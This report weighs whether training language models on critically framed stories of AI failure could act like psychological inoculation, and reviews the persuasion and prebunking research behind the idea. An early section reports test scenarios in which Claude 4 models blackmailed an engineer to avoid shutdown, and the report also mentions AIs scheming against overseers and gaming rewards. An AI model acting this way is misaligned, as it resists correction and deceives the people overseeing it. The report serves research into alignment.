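# Psychological inoculation as an analogy for training language models on stories of AI failure

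## What is psychological inoculation, and why compare it with training a language model?

Inoculation theory is a social psychology theory about how people come to resist persuasion. Its central idea comes from vaccination, in which a weakened virus prepares the body for the real one. A psychological inoculation presents a weakened argument against something a person believes, along with the reasons the argument fails, so that the person can hold on to the belief when they meet a stronger argument. Psychologists have worked on the theory since the early 1960s, at first with beliefs about health and more recently with misinformation.

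Language models, the systems behind AI assistants such as Claude, learn from huge amounts of human writing, some of which describes machines that lie, seize power or kill. Some researchers suspect that such text makes models behave worse. But if people resist an attack better after meeting a weak version of it, as the idea of psychological inoculation holds, a model might behave better after training on accounts of AI misconduct that also criticise the misconduct. Few people have described the possibility in these terms, so most of the evidence comes from two literatures that developed separately, one on persuasion and the other on training data.

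### The theory in people

Psychological inoculation theory compares a person whose beliefs have never been challenged to someone raised in a germ-free environment. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), William McGuire assumed that people tend to protect their beliefs by avoiding counterarguments, and seldom by building up reasons for the beliefs. Someone who has never heard anybody dispute that you should brush your teeth after every meal is very sure of it, but has no answer to a plausible opponent. McGuire called such universally accepted beliefs cultural truisms. Exposure to a few counterarguments, each with a detailed refutation, should stimulate defences that the person never needed before, much as a weakened virus does in an untested immune system.

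The more obvious way to strengthen a belief is to give people only arguments in its favour. McGuire called this a supportive defence and expected little from it on its own, because people who have never doubted a belief find further arguments for it obvious and have no motive to learn them.

Later accounts split an inoculation message into two parts. Compton, Jackson and Dimmock (2016), in *Persuading Others to Avoid Persuasion*, describe *threat* as the recipient's recognition that a position they hold is vulnerable, which gives them a motive to defend it. *Refutational preemption* is raising and answering a counterargument before an opponent can use it. Their example is a message for teenagers who already dislike smoking. It opens with a warning that friends will put strong pressure on them to change that attitude. It then presents a claim the friends may make, that smoking isn't really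 bad for you, and explains why it is false. A supportive message would only list the harms of smoking.

"Threat" is a technical term here. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory*, a 2026 review, treats it as something like a threshold: the message has to unsettle the recipient enough to trigger a defence, but alarm beyond that point does not necessarily increase resistance. An explicit warning is the usual way to unsettle people, but a counterargument in the message can do so by itself.

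Compton and colleagues add that the recipient must already hold the attitude in question, and that the writer of the message must know some of the arguments opponents are likely to use. In its classic form, inoculation therefore protects an existing attitude rather than creating a new one.

Much of the recent work is called *prebunking*. Van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025), in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, use the word for any intervention meant to stop people believing misinformation in the first place. Debunking corrects it afterwards. Inoculation is the most common form of prebunking. Some inoculations address one false claim, while others teach people to spot the tricks that many false claims share, such as emotional manipulation or faulty logic. Some supply a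 finished refutation, and others ask people to produce their own, often in a game. Writers of text about AI would face a similar choice of target. A story could warn against a single act, such as blackmail, or challenge a line of reasoning that might excuse many different acts.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a program that predicts text. In *pretraining*, the first and by far the largest stage of training, the model receives the opening of a document, such as a news article or a forum conversation, and learns to predict what comes next. *The persona selection model*, published by Claude's developer Anthropic, compares the resulting model to a very sophisticated autocomplete engine. To continue a novel well, such an engine has to simulate the characters, including robots in science fiction. It can already serve as a crude assistant if someone lays out a document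 as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, because the model will fill in what that assistant would plausibly write.

In *post-training*, developers then shape the assistant character by reinforcing knowledgeable and helpful answers and suppressing harmful ones. According to Anthropic, this refines a character that the model could already play. The company is confident that this is an important part of what happens, but less sure that it is a complete explanation, or that it will stay true as post-training grows longer.

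Many developers now put a stage called *midtraining* between pretraining and posttraining. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses it for a phase that continues training on general text while mixing in specialised material, such as code, mathematics or examples of instructions. Midtraining is a convenient stage at which to add a particular kind of story, since it doesn't require training the model again from the beginning.

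The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the full training recipe for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Midtraining used 100 billion, about a sixtieth as many, and the models then trained on another 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents to learn to handle longer inputs. In post-training, the main models first imitated example answers, then learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally attempted tasks and received rewards for good results. For the larger of the two model sizes, everything before post-training took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.

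So most of the text about AI that a model is trained on comes in the first stage, and most of that text was written for people to read.

### Why the training text contains AI failure stories

In this report, an *AI failure story* is any text, factual or fictional, in which an AI deceives, seeks power or otherwise misbehaves. Anthropic cites HAL 9000, the ship's computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the Terminator as examples of the negative associations that come with being an AI. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) refers to thousands of stories, novels and film scripts that repeat our most common myths. AI safety papers add to these stories by describing, often in detail, how a system might plot against its overseers or collect rewards without doing the task.

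Nobody has a good count of these failure stories. The closest available figures come from an experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which used a blocklist to find AI-related documents in its training data. The blocklist flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. These figures are a poor guide to the number of failure stories, because the blocklist was designed to catch general discussion of AI as well as evil machines, but they do suggest that AI is not a rare topic in training data.

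Researchers call an AI *misaligned* when it acts towards ends that its developers or users don't want. *Self-fulfilling misalignment* is the hypothesis that a model may become misaligned because its training text describes misaligned AIs. Pretraining text contains many AIs, and the model is thought to learn from them how likely an AI character is to behave in various good and bad ways. Tice and colleagues call this distribution of behaviours the *alignment prior*. When a prompt has the model respond as an AI assistant, the model would draw on this prior, so the more often AIs in the text deceive people, the more likely the model should be to do the same.

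A case from Anthropic shows why people take this seriously. In fictional test scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mostly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. The scenarios put the model in control of software tools, and in that unfamiliar setting it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. The models also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if post-training had tied good conduct to one particular character. Kutasov and colleagues think the expectations learned in pretraining most likely came from science fiction, but this is the weakest part of their explanation. The name test points to pretraining in general, and it doesn't show whether those expectations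 came from novels, safety papers or the ordinary record of how people behave when cornered.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that this is unlikely to matter much, because pretraining has only a minority influence on a model's alignment. It too cites Claude 4 as evidence, since the model mostly behaves like the helpful assistant it was trained to be and not like the Terminator. Both descriptions of Claude 4 can be right, because a model can follow its post-training nearly all the time and still lapse in rare situations that post-training missed. Good average behavior is less reassuring when those lapses are serious, as blackmail is.

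Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher, described the phenomenon as still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Tice and colleagues, who cite Turner's 2025 essay for the term, pretrained models on differing amounts of text about AI and did find an effect on the models' choices.

### What critical framing would add

*Critical framing* means telling an AI failure story as a failure, with a warning, criticism or refutation in the text itself. It comes in degrees. Most of the famous stories already present their machines' behavior as bad, but only loosely. For example, *2001* presents HAL's behavior as wrong without examining HAL's reasons in detail. A text closer to refutational preemption would state the AI's justification for deceiving its operators and then explain where that justification goes wrong. A disapproving comment at the end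 of an existing story would fall somewhere in between.

If the science-fiction hypothesis is right, and stories about villainous machines have taught models to misbehave, then the loose kind of disapproval did not prevent it. The case for critical framing would then have to rest on the more explicit kinds.

Some evidence suggests that explanation helps. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant passed up a chance to act unethically, its rate of misconduct in similar tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned about its values, the best version reduced the rate to about 3%. But these transcripts paired good behaviour with reasons, and failure stories, which pair bad behaviour with criticism, may work quite differently.

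### Harm, recognition and resistance

Arguments about AI failure stories easily run together three claims about what exposure does to a model.

One possibility is that the more misconduct a model's training text contains, the more the model misbehaves. This is self-fulfilling misalignment, and something roughly similar happens in people. Repeating a statement makes it seem truer, even to those who know it is false, which is why van der Linden and colleagues advise against repeating misinformation without a correction.

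A separate claim is that exposure teaches a model to *recognise* misconduct. A model trained on many descriptions of deception should be better at finding deception in a record of another system's actions. Anyone who hopes to use AI to check AI will want that ability, and would have reason to worry about removing every such description from the training set. But recognising deception is different from avoiding it, since a competent fraudster is also good at spotting fraud. Research on people has a similar gap. Van der Linden and colleagues describe a YouTube field study in which short videos improved viewers' recognition of manipulation techniques, but they note that no field study of this kind has measured behaviour such as sharing misinformation.

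A further claim is that exposure makes a model *resist* misconduct under pressure, and only this claim describes inoculation. Suppose a developer trains two models that are alike except that one has seen critically framed failure stories. Both then face pressure to misbehave, such as a user with a clever justification or an impending shutdown. If inoculation works, the model that saw the stories should be less likely to give in.

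All three claims could be true of the same document. A research paper on scheming AIs might make a model slightly more prone to scheme but much better at detecting schemes, and adding a refutation to the paper might make the model more resistant. Evidence of harm from ordinary failure stories therefore doesn't rule out inoculation, since those stories may have lacked a refutation, and a high score at classifying deception isn't evidence that inoculation works.

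Good conduct under pressure would not by itself show that inoculation had worked. Kutasov and colleagues also reduced misconduct by training on fictional stories in which AIs behave admirably. In McGuire's terms, this is close to a supportive defence, because the stories offer a good example and need not contain an attack to refute. If good examples alone can produce a well-behaved model, a fair test of inoculation has to include them as a comparison. To support inoculation, the criticised misconduct would have to add some resistance that the good examples do not.

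## How does inoculation work in people?

To test his theory, McGuire needed beliefs that his subjects had never heard anyone attack, and he found them in health. According to *Resistance to Persuasion* (Vinson, 1978), at least three-quarters of the students McGuire surveyed gave certain statements the highest rating, 15 out of 15. Besides the one about brushing your teeth, these included that mental illness is not contagious, that penicillin has almost always done good, and that everyone should have a yearly chest X-ray to catch tuberculosis early.

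These cultural truisms also suited the experiments because nearly everyone starts close to the top of the belief scale. That leaves plenty of room for an attack to lower the belief and for a defence to prevent the drop. But results about toothbrushing may not apply to beliefs that people argue about.

### The first experiment

McGuire and Papageorgis published the first inoculation experiment in 1961, in *The Relative Efficacy of Various Types of Prior Belief-Defense in Producing Immunity Against Persuasion*. Students were told they were taking a test of verbal and analytical skill, and they believed it. In the first session they worked through supportive and refutational defences of several truisms. The refutational defences presented counterarguments and answered them. Two days later the students read a strong attack on each truism and rated their belief in it on a 15-point scale. For comparison,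 the experiment also measured belief after an attack with no defence, and belief with neither an attack nor a defence.

When the truisms were not attacked, students gave them a mean rating of 12.62, which is near certainty. A three-paragraph attack with no defence beforehand lowered the mean to 6.64, between "uncertain" and "probably false". With a supportive defence before the attack, the mean was 7.39, not significantly better than with no defence. With a refutational defence, it was about 10.3. Refuting counterarguments in advance therefore prevented roughly three-fifths of the drop, while supportive arguments prevented about an eighth.

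Before the attack, however, students who had read or written supportive arguments were the most confident in their beliefs, at about 14.3, against 13.9 for those with a refutational defence. McGuire later called this the "paper tiger" effect. Anyone who judged the two defences by students' confidence before the attack would have chosen the supportive one, which gave almost no protection.

An important limitation of the experiment is that the attack used the same counterarguments that the refutational defence had already answered. Students in that group, unlike those in the supportive group, had in effect seen the answers. The result fits McGuire's theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that people can remember a rebuttal for two days.

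### The 2023 replication

Nobody repeated this experiment directly until 2023, when Fransen, Mollen and colleagues ran a version of it online with Dutch students (*Sixty Years Later*). They kept one of the original truisms, about the benefits of antibiotics, and added a newer one, that investing in education is very important. Each student read inoculating essays on both topics, supportive essays on both, or nothing. The students rated their beliefs at the end of that session, and again two to seven days later after reading an attack. The analysis included 679 of the 1,331 students who began.

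| Defence | 1961: before attack | 1961: after attack | 2023: before attack | 2023: after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.62 | 6.64 | 13.13 | 10.91 |
| Supportive | 14.3 | 7.39 | 13.38 | 10.97 |
| Refutational | 13.9 | 10.3 | 12.91 | 11.51 |

Fransen and colleagues defined resistance as a smaller fall in belief between the two ratings. Averaged across the two topics, belief fell by 1.40 points in the inoculation group, 2.40 in the supportive group and 2.22 in the group that read nothing. Inoculation therefore protected belief better than either alternative, as it had in 1961. Its advantage over no treatment was about half what Fransen and colleagues estimate for the original experiment, although the 1961 paper left out too many statistics for anyone to calculate the original effect exactly.

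The results also differed by topic. On education, inoculation clearly beat both alternatives. On antibiotics, it beat the supportive essays, but the inoculated group's fall of 1.06 points was too close to the untreated group's 1.40 to count as a difference. Fransen and colleagues suggest that arguments written more than sixty years ago may have lost credibility, and that students who had read nothing about antibiotics may have found their own beliefs hard to rate. Either explanation could be true, but the study tested neither.

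The benefit is smaller when measured by what students ended up believing than by how far their belief fell. The inoculated students started slightly lower than the others, probably because their essays had just shown them some objections, and their average belief ended only about 0.6 points higher than in the other two groups. The results may also be distorted because students who rated either belief below 10 after the first session could not continue. This rule would have removed anyone whom an inoculating essay had talked out of a belief. The three groups ended up similar in size, so the distortion may be small.

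The supportive essays failed in the same way as before. On antibiotics, they put students nearly a point ahead of the untreated group, but almost none of that lead remained after the attack.

### From threat to resistance

In McGuire's account, threat motivates people to strengthen a belief they already hold. They think of reasons for it and answers to objections, which they would otherwise have seen as a waste of time. This gives them arguments and practice, so they can argue back when a stronger attack comes. McGuire and Papageorgis (1962) wrote that the weakened counterarguments should be strong enough to stimulate a person's defences but not so strong that they overcome them.

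Their 1962 experiment gives the best early evidence that threat has an effect. They warned only some students of the coming attack. The warned students ended with a mean belief of 11.67, against 10.93 for the rest, and almost all of this gain came from students with supportive defences. One would expect this if supportive defences are weaker because they lack threat. Readers of a refutation already learn that objections exist, so a warning adds little, whereas readers of a supportive essay have only the warning to unsettle them.

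Reassurance should then do the opposite. As Vinson describes it, Anderson and McGuire (1965) found that reassuring students beforehand did weaken the supportive defence and left the refutational defences as effective as before. But in another of McGuire's experiments, high reassurance produced more resistance than low reassurance. McGuire attributed this to the reassurance coming after the threat, when students already had a motive to defend themselves. This may be right, but the explanation was made to fit a surprising result.

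In the 1961 experiment, reading a defence (called a passive defence) protected students better than writing one (an active defence). After the attack, students who had read refutations averaged about 11.3, and students who had written their own averaged about 9.3. If practice matters, writing should presumably have helped more, but what the students wrote was not very good. Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, notes that about half the students who wrote without an outline produced one defensive argument or none. Those who had an outline mostly reworded it.

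McGuire had expected this, because people who have never defended a truism have little to say in its favour, and an active refutational defence leaves them facing an objection they may be unable to answer. In a later experiment, he found that passive defence still worked better when the attack used the counterarguments from the defence, but active defence worked better when the attack used different ones. He thought that writers stuck with an unanswered objection had a reason to keep looking for information, while readers who received a complete answer could stop there.

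Most inoculation researchers today give participants something to read, as Fransen and colleagues did, although games designed to fight misinformation have brought back a kind of active defence.

### Protection against arguments that nobody has refuted

If inoculation protects people only against the arguments in the message, whoever writes the message has to predict every argument an opponent might use. Protection against arguments the message doesn't cover would be much more useful. It would also be much better evidence for the theory, because it could not come from remembering a specific rebuttal.

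Papageorgis and McGuire (1961) tested whether refuting some counterarguments to a belief also protects it against others. The attack came a week after the defence. Mean belief was 13.23 with no attack and 5.73 after an attack alone. Students who had read refutations of different arguments from those in the attack ended at 8.70, so their belief fell about 40% less than it did after an attack alone. Students who had read refutations of the same arguments did not do significantly better.

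In the same year, McGuire published an experiment on 168 students that seems to contradict this. The defence and the attack took place in a single two-hour session. Refutation gave almost complete protection against the arguments it had covered. Belief ended at 12.16, compared with 12.44 for students who saw no attack. Refutation gave no protection against new arguments, where belief ended at 9.96, compared with 9.94 for students who saw an attack without any defence.

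McGuire thought the delay explained the difference. Threat makes people want to find support for a belief, but finding it takes time, and these students had only minutes. He predicted that protection against new arguments would grow for a while after the message, then fade as the motive wore off. A result from the same experiment supports this explanation. Students who read a supportive essay as well as the refutation did resist new arguments, ending at 11.25, presumably because the essay gave them support they would otherwise have needed time to find. The supportive essay alone, with no refutation to create a threat, did not help significantly.

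An experiment in 1962 supported the prediction more directly. Protection against new arguments was stronger two days after the defence than immediately after it, while protection against the refuted arguments declined slowly over a week. In a further experiment, with no delay between defence and attack, refuting the arguments used in the attack reduced its effect by about 60%, and refuting different ones reduced it by about 30%. However, the attack was fairly weak, and neither defence was significantly better than none.

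It is less clear whether the students were building up arguments during the delay. Papageorgis and McGuire asked them to write answers to the attack. Inoculated students wrote slightly more answers than students with no defence, and judges rated their answers slightly higher, at 3.19 against 3.01 on a five-point scale. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and Vinson points out that the judges were high school teachers with no training in rating arguments.

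The result was much clearer on a different measure, how credible students found the arguments in the attack. Students who had read either kind of refutation rated the arguments' credibility at about 46 out of 70, compared with 54 for students who had read none. Perhaps they had learned that objections to the truism tend to be poor, and so marked down the next ones. This would protect a true belief just as well as having good replies, but somebody who discounts every objection will discount the sound ones too. Researchers studying misinformation later raised the same worry.

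Discounting alone doesn't explain all the evidence either. It should work immediately, but in McGuire's experiment on 168 students, refutation gave no protection against new arguments within the same session. The early experiments support the protective effect more strongly than they support either explanation of it.

### How much of the theory do the results support?

Much of the evidence that inoculation works is weak evidence for the theory behind it, because a simpler theory predicts the same success. People who have just read a good answer to an argument will probably find the argument less convincing, whether or not anything has threatened them. This is enough to explain the main result of 1961. The 2023 replication does not rule this explanation out, because it did not compare refuted arguments with new ones.

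The order of refutation and attack also made little difference in McGuire's one-session experiment, which is awkward for the analogy. When the refutation dealt with the same arguments as the attack, belief ended at 12.16 for students who read the refutation first and 12.31 for those who read it afterwards. If inoculation works by preparing defences in advance, one would expect the order to matter. McGuire had predicted that defences would work better after the attack, because the attack would show people that they needed them, but this did not happen to any appreciable extent either. He suggested that order may make little difference when everything takes place in one sitting. That is a fair point, but for the arguments it covers, a refutation in this experiment looks more like an ordinary correction than a vaccine.

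There are also doubts about McGuire's assumption that truisms are fragile because people avoid, or never meet, arguments against them. Foster gave psychology students five minutes to write arguments against truisms and against less widely accepted statements. They wrote about as many arguments against the truisms as against the other statements, and Foster judged the arguments against the truisms not unreasonable, though nobody scored their quality. Writing these arguments also moved some students' opinions toward what they had written. So the truisms were fragile, but ignorance of the objections can't be the whole reason.

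The broadest test of the theory is *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (Banas and Rains, 2010), which combined the results of many experiments. Fransen and colleagues report its effect sizes as Cohen's *f*, which measures the differences between groups relative to the spread of scores within them. By convention, an *f* of 0.10 is small and 0.25 is medium. The average inoculated person scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher than the average untreated person (*f* = 0.21) and about 0.2 higher than the average person who had read a supportive message (*f* = 0.11).

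The second comparison matters more for the theory because it tests whether meeting a counterargument adds anything to hearing good reasons for the belief. Only about half of the studies included this comparison. The analysis leaves out McGuire's own experiments because they reported too few statistics, so the averages describe what later researchers found. Some of those researchers found no effect, or an effect in the wrong direction.

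Banas and Rains also tested predictions about the mechanism, with mixed results. Refuting arguments that differed from those in the later attack protected people about as well as refuting the same ones. This supports the theory's most useful claim, and people's memory of specific rebuttals cannot explain it. But resistance did not reliably increase with threat, and it did not rise and then fall over time as McGuire had predicted.

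Threat may still matter despite these failures. Studies in a meta-analysis differ in topic, audience and wording as well as in threat, and those differences can hide a real effect. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* also suggests that threat may have a threshold, above which more threat has no effect. But a threshold would make the theory harder to test, because an experiment in which extra threat had no effect would no longer count against it.

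The case that inoculation does more than ordinary correction therefore rests on only two results. First, McGuire's early work and the meta-analysis both support the claim that inoculation protects people against new arguments. Second, in the forewarning experiment, a warning with no new information about the topic made supportive arguments more effective. There is much less evidence that inoculation works by making people feel threatened, which then leads them to counterargue privately.

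### Beliefs that people already dispute

Beliefs that were once truisms can stop being truisms. When Vinson tested students in 1978, they gave the top rating on only 20 of 80 scales, or 25%, where McGuire had found at least 75%. In a pilot test for the 2023 replication, the original statements each averaged between 6.25 and 11.73, below the minimum of 13 that Fransen and colleagues had set for a truism. The public has also heard many attacks on the beliefs that people now most want to protect, such as those about vaccines or climate change.

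McGuire warned in 1961 that some of his findings might not extend to controversial beliefs. People who know that others disagree with them are already motivated to collect supporting arguments, so a supportive defence should work better than it does for a truism. They might also avoid a refutational message, because it would remind them how strong the opposing case is.

Pryor and Steinfatt (1978) were more optimistic. According to Vinson's summary, they argued that inoculation can work on a belief that has been attacked before, as long as the particular attack is new, just as someone who has had chickenpox can still benefit from a measles vaccine. They tested beliefs at three levels of initial agreement, and attacked them either immediately after the defence or a week later.

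Supportive and refutational defences both gave complete protection to beliefs that students held strongly. Pryor's explanation was that these statements were no longer truisms, and that the students, knowing that people disputed them, had a reason to use whatever material they received. The two defences were also about equally effective for moderately held beliefs. Both results agree with McGuire's warning and remove much of refutation's advantage.

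The pattern changed again for beliefs that students were nearly neutral about. Supportive arguments did not protect these beliefs. Refuting the arguments that later appeared in the attack protected them immediately and after a week, but refuting different arguments helped only when the attack came immediately. This is hard to reconcile with McGuire's account, in which protection against new arguments takes time to develop. Perhaps people without a strong opinion don't much mind a threat to it, and so never do the extra work of building defenses.

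Other studies of disputed topics have found more support for refutation. Szybillo and Heslin (1973) applied inoculation to a controversial issue in marketing and found that every type of defence gave some resistance, and that refutation gave more than direct support. In *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, Quereshi and Strauss (1980) had people defend a disputed belief aloud, and their results also supported an inoculating effect. So inoculation can work on beliefs that aren't truisms, but its advantage over supporting arguments seems to vary a good deal from one belief to another.

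Inoculation is harder when people don't already hold the belief. If they have no opinion, the message must persuade them before it can protect their new belief. If they hold the opposite opinion, the "counterargument" in the message is one of their own reasons, so refuting it attacks their view. If threat does motivate people to defend what they believe, the message could even strengthen the opinion it was meant to weaken.

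Two-sided messages can also change the minds of people who disagree. During the Second World War, Hovland and colleagues studied how to persuade American soldiers that the war would not end soon. Among soldiers who initially disagreed, two-sided messages changed more opinions than one-sided ones. Lumsdaine and Janis (1953) later found that two-sided messages also left people more resistant to propaganda they heard afterwards. Someone who starts out disagreeing would have to be persuaded first and then protected against opposing arguments.

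An experiment can separate these stages only if it measures belief before the message, after the message and again after the attack. Fransen and colleagues recommend this design for future work. Many inoculation studies have measured belief only at the end, so a high score could mean that the message protected an existing belief or that it created one. Tests on a language model would be ambiguous in the same way, because a model begins pretraining with no belief to protect.

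## Does prebunking improve judgement or only suspicion?

McGuire chose both the belief his students defended and the attack on it. People who read the news meet claims on every subject, and nobody can say in advance which will be false, so most modern prebunking tries to teach the skill of telling misleading content from sound content. Success is then harder to measure. A student who still believed in brushing after every meal had clearly resisted the attack, but a reader who calls a fake headline fake may have recognised that it was misleading or may have started to call most headlines fake.

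### Games, videos and messages

Psychologists call an inoculation *issue-based* if it answers one false claim and *technique-based* if it explains a trick that many false claims share, such as quoting a fake expert. A technique-based message can prepare people for claims nobody has made yet, much as McGuire hoped that refuting some arguments would protect a belief against others. But honest writers use some of the same tricks, so readers who learn to distrust a trick may also distrust the honest writers who use it.

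The best-known technique-based treatment is Bad News, a free browser game that takes about 15 minutes. The player runs a fake news operation and tries to gain followers without losing all credibility. Winning requires six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarising groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reports that people have played it more than a million times. Go Viral!, a similar five-minute game, covers three techniques common in COVID-19 misinformation. These games are odd inoculations in McGuire's terms, because the player has no particular belief to defend and spends most of the time practising the attack. Most experiments ask players to rate a few headlines on a seven-point scale before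 and after the game.

Short videos require less effort, since people only have to watch. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested such videos in the laboratory and then as YouTube ads aimed at people who follow US political news. Within a day, YouTube users took a quiz on identifying the technique that the video explained. Those who had seen the video were about 5% to 10% better at recognising it.

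Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026), in *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, tested prebunking on Instagram. Their 19-second advertisement warned British users aged 18 to 34 about emotional manipulation, using the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer" as the weakened dose. One to ten days later, a poll showed users an invented headline and offered two answers. Of the 403 people who answered in the treated group, 59.6% recognised the emotional manipulation, compared with 38.2% of the 403 in the control group. Five months later the gap was much the same, at 66.4% against 44.0%, though the respondents were probably different people.

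A gap of 21 points is large for 19 seconds of video, and the advertisement cost only $8.25 per thousand showings. But the comparison is rough because Instagram's tools did not allow full randomisation, the treated group included only people who had watched at least half the video, and about 1% of users answered the poll. The outcome measure is a bigger problem. The poll asked about a single headline, which was manipulative, so a viewer who had come to see manipulation everywhere would also have answered correctly.

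### Separating skill from suspicion

Psychologists' standard tool for this problem is signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, as the psychologist Tom Stafford recounts in *Helping people spot misinformation*. An operator who reports every blip as an aircraft never misses one but raises many false alarms. To judge the operator, you need to know how often they report real aircraft and how often they mistake static for aircraft.

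The same holds for headlines. Let *H* be the share of false items that a person calls false, and *F* the share of true items that the person wrongly calls false. The function *z* turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Two formulas then separate skill from suspicion:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

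The first quantity, *d′*, measures *discrimination*. It is zero for someone who calls true items "false" as often as false items, and it grows as the difference between the two shares increases. The second, *c*, measures *response bias*, a general lean towards one answer. With *H* and *F* defined this way, a negative *c* means a lean towards "false".

The formulas assume that every headline gives the reader some impression of falsity, which is stronger on average for false headlines than for true ones, though the two ranges overlap a lot. The reader calls a headline false when the impression passes some cut-off. Discrimination is the distance between the two averages, and bias is the position of the cut-off. A reader can move the cut-off at will, but can only increase the distance by getting better at reading headlines. The same assumptions apply to a language model that sorts true claims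 from false ones.

Suppose that before playing a prebunking game, someone labels 70% of false items and 30% of true items as false. Then *d′* is 0.52 + 0.52, or about 1.05, and *c* is 0. After the game, the rates are 80% and 42%. The person catches more false items, but *d′* is 0.84 + 0.20, still about 1.04, and *c* has fallen to −0.32. The person is no better at telling true items from false ones and is just more willing to say "false". If judgement improved with no added suspicion, the rates might instead be 75% and 25%, which would raise *d′* to 1.35 and leave *c* at 0.

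In a study that reported only how many fakes people caught, the first of these changes would look like a success, and a bigger one than the real improvement. The harm it does depends on how much of what people read is true. In a feed of 1,000 items of which 50 are false, this person would catch five more fakes but wrongly reject 114 more true stories. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) make the same point about using such games widely in *Re-examining the bad news game*, since most people see far more true news than false.

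Researchers who do test true items can still misread the results if they only compare how far the two sets of ratings moved. A player might call just 2% of true headlines false because they are so familiar, and catch only half of the fakes because they are hard to spot. If the player then becomes more suspicious but no better at telling the two apart, so that *d′* stays the same, the share of fakes caught could rise from 50% to 69% while the share of true headlines rejected rises only from 2% to 6%. The larger change for fakes would wrongly suggest that the game had taught people about fakes in particular.

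Because most experiments use rating scales, researchers often replace *d′* with a measure that uses every point on the scale. They treat each rating in turn as the cut-off, plot the resulting pairs of shares as a curve, and take the area under it. An area of 0.5 means guessing and 1.0 means perfect sorting. The area is roughly the chance that a randomly chosen true headline gets a better rating than a randomly chosen fake. A companion measure of bias runs from −1 to +1. Positive values mean a lean towards "false", which is the opposite of the sign convention for *c* above.

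### Reanalysing the games

Roozenbeek and van der Linden's first evaluation of Bad News, in 2019, used roughly the comparison just described. More than 14,000 players rated three fake headlines and two true ones before and after the game. Ratings of the fake headlines fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the true ones fell by no more than 0.04. Roozenbeek and van der Linden concluded that the game helped people spot misinformation.

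Modirrousta-Galian and Higham applied signal detection to these data and to four later papers on Bad News or Go Viral!. In the 2019 data they found a small improvement in discrimination, from 0.88 to 0.91, and a larger shift towards judging headlines "false". They did not credit the game with the improvement, because the true headlines described events that had received heavy press coverage worldwide, while the original researchers had made up the fake ones. People who are sure that a headline is true will still believe it after the game makes them more suspicious, so the added suspicion will affect only their judgements of the fakes.

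Experiments with a control group are more informative. Four of those in the reanalysis compared players with people who played Tetris or did nothing. The table gives average scores before and after the game, with all later tests combined.

| Experiment | Discrimination, players | Discrimination, controls | Lean towards "false", players | Lean towards "false", controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News (Basol, 2020) | .73 → .75 | .70 → .71 | .07 → .24 | .03 → .07 |
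| Bad News (Maertens, 2021, first) | .88 → .88 | .87 → .86 | −.16 → .14 | −.21 → −.14 |
| Bad News (Maertens, 2021, second) | .74 → .77 | .71 → .71 | .05 → .20 | −.01 → .03 |
| Go Viral! (Basol, 2021) | .86 → .89 | .84 → .86 | .05 → .21 | .08 → .11 |

The ability to tell true from false barely changed in either group, but the players became clearly more inclined to answer "false". In the Go Viral! experiment, both groups improved at the task only on a test a week later, which used easier headlines.

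Modirrousta-Galian and Higham then combined all the experiments. Players became more suspicious than control groups. Their lean towards "false" was 0.41 standard deviations greater, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. They also gained 0.08 standard deviations in discrimination, but that could easily be chance. The title of their paper is too firm, because their figures imply that the true gain in discrimination could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, so a modest improvement remains possible.

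It is less clear why players became more suspicious. The game may remind people that fake news is common. Players may also have learned to spot manipulative language and then found it in true stories, where it does occur. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite a study of six reputable American newspapers whose coverage of COVID-19 was highly polarised, and polarisation is one of the six techniques in Bad News. Another possible cause is that most of the tests contained many more fakes than true headlines, and people who notice this will start to answer "false" more often, whatever game they have played. But the Go Viral! study used equal numbers and still found the shift, so the imbalance can't be the whole explanation.

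Other laboratories have since collected new data. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, tested 353 Canadian students and found the same pattern, with more "false" answers and little if any change in discrimination. Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke used a larger set of real online headlines and found that Bad News changed neither measure.

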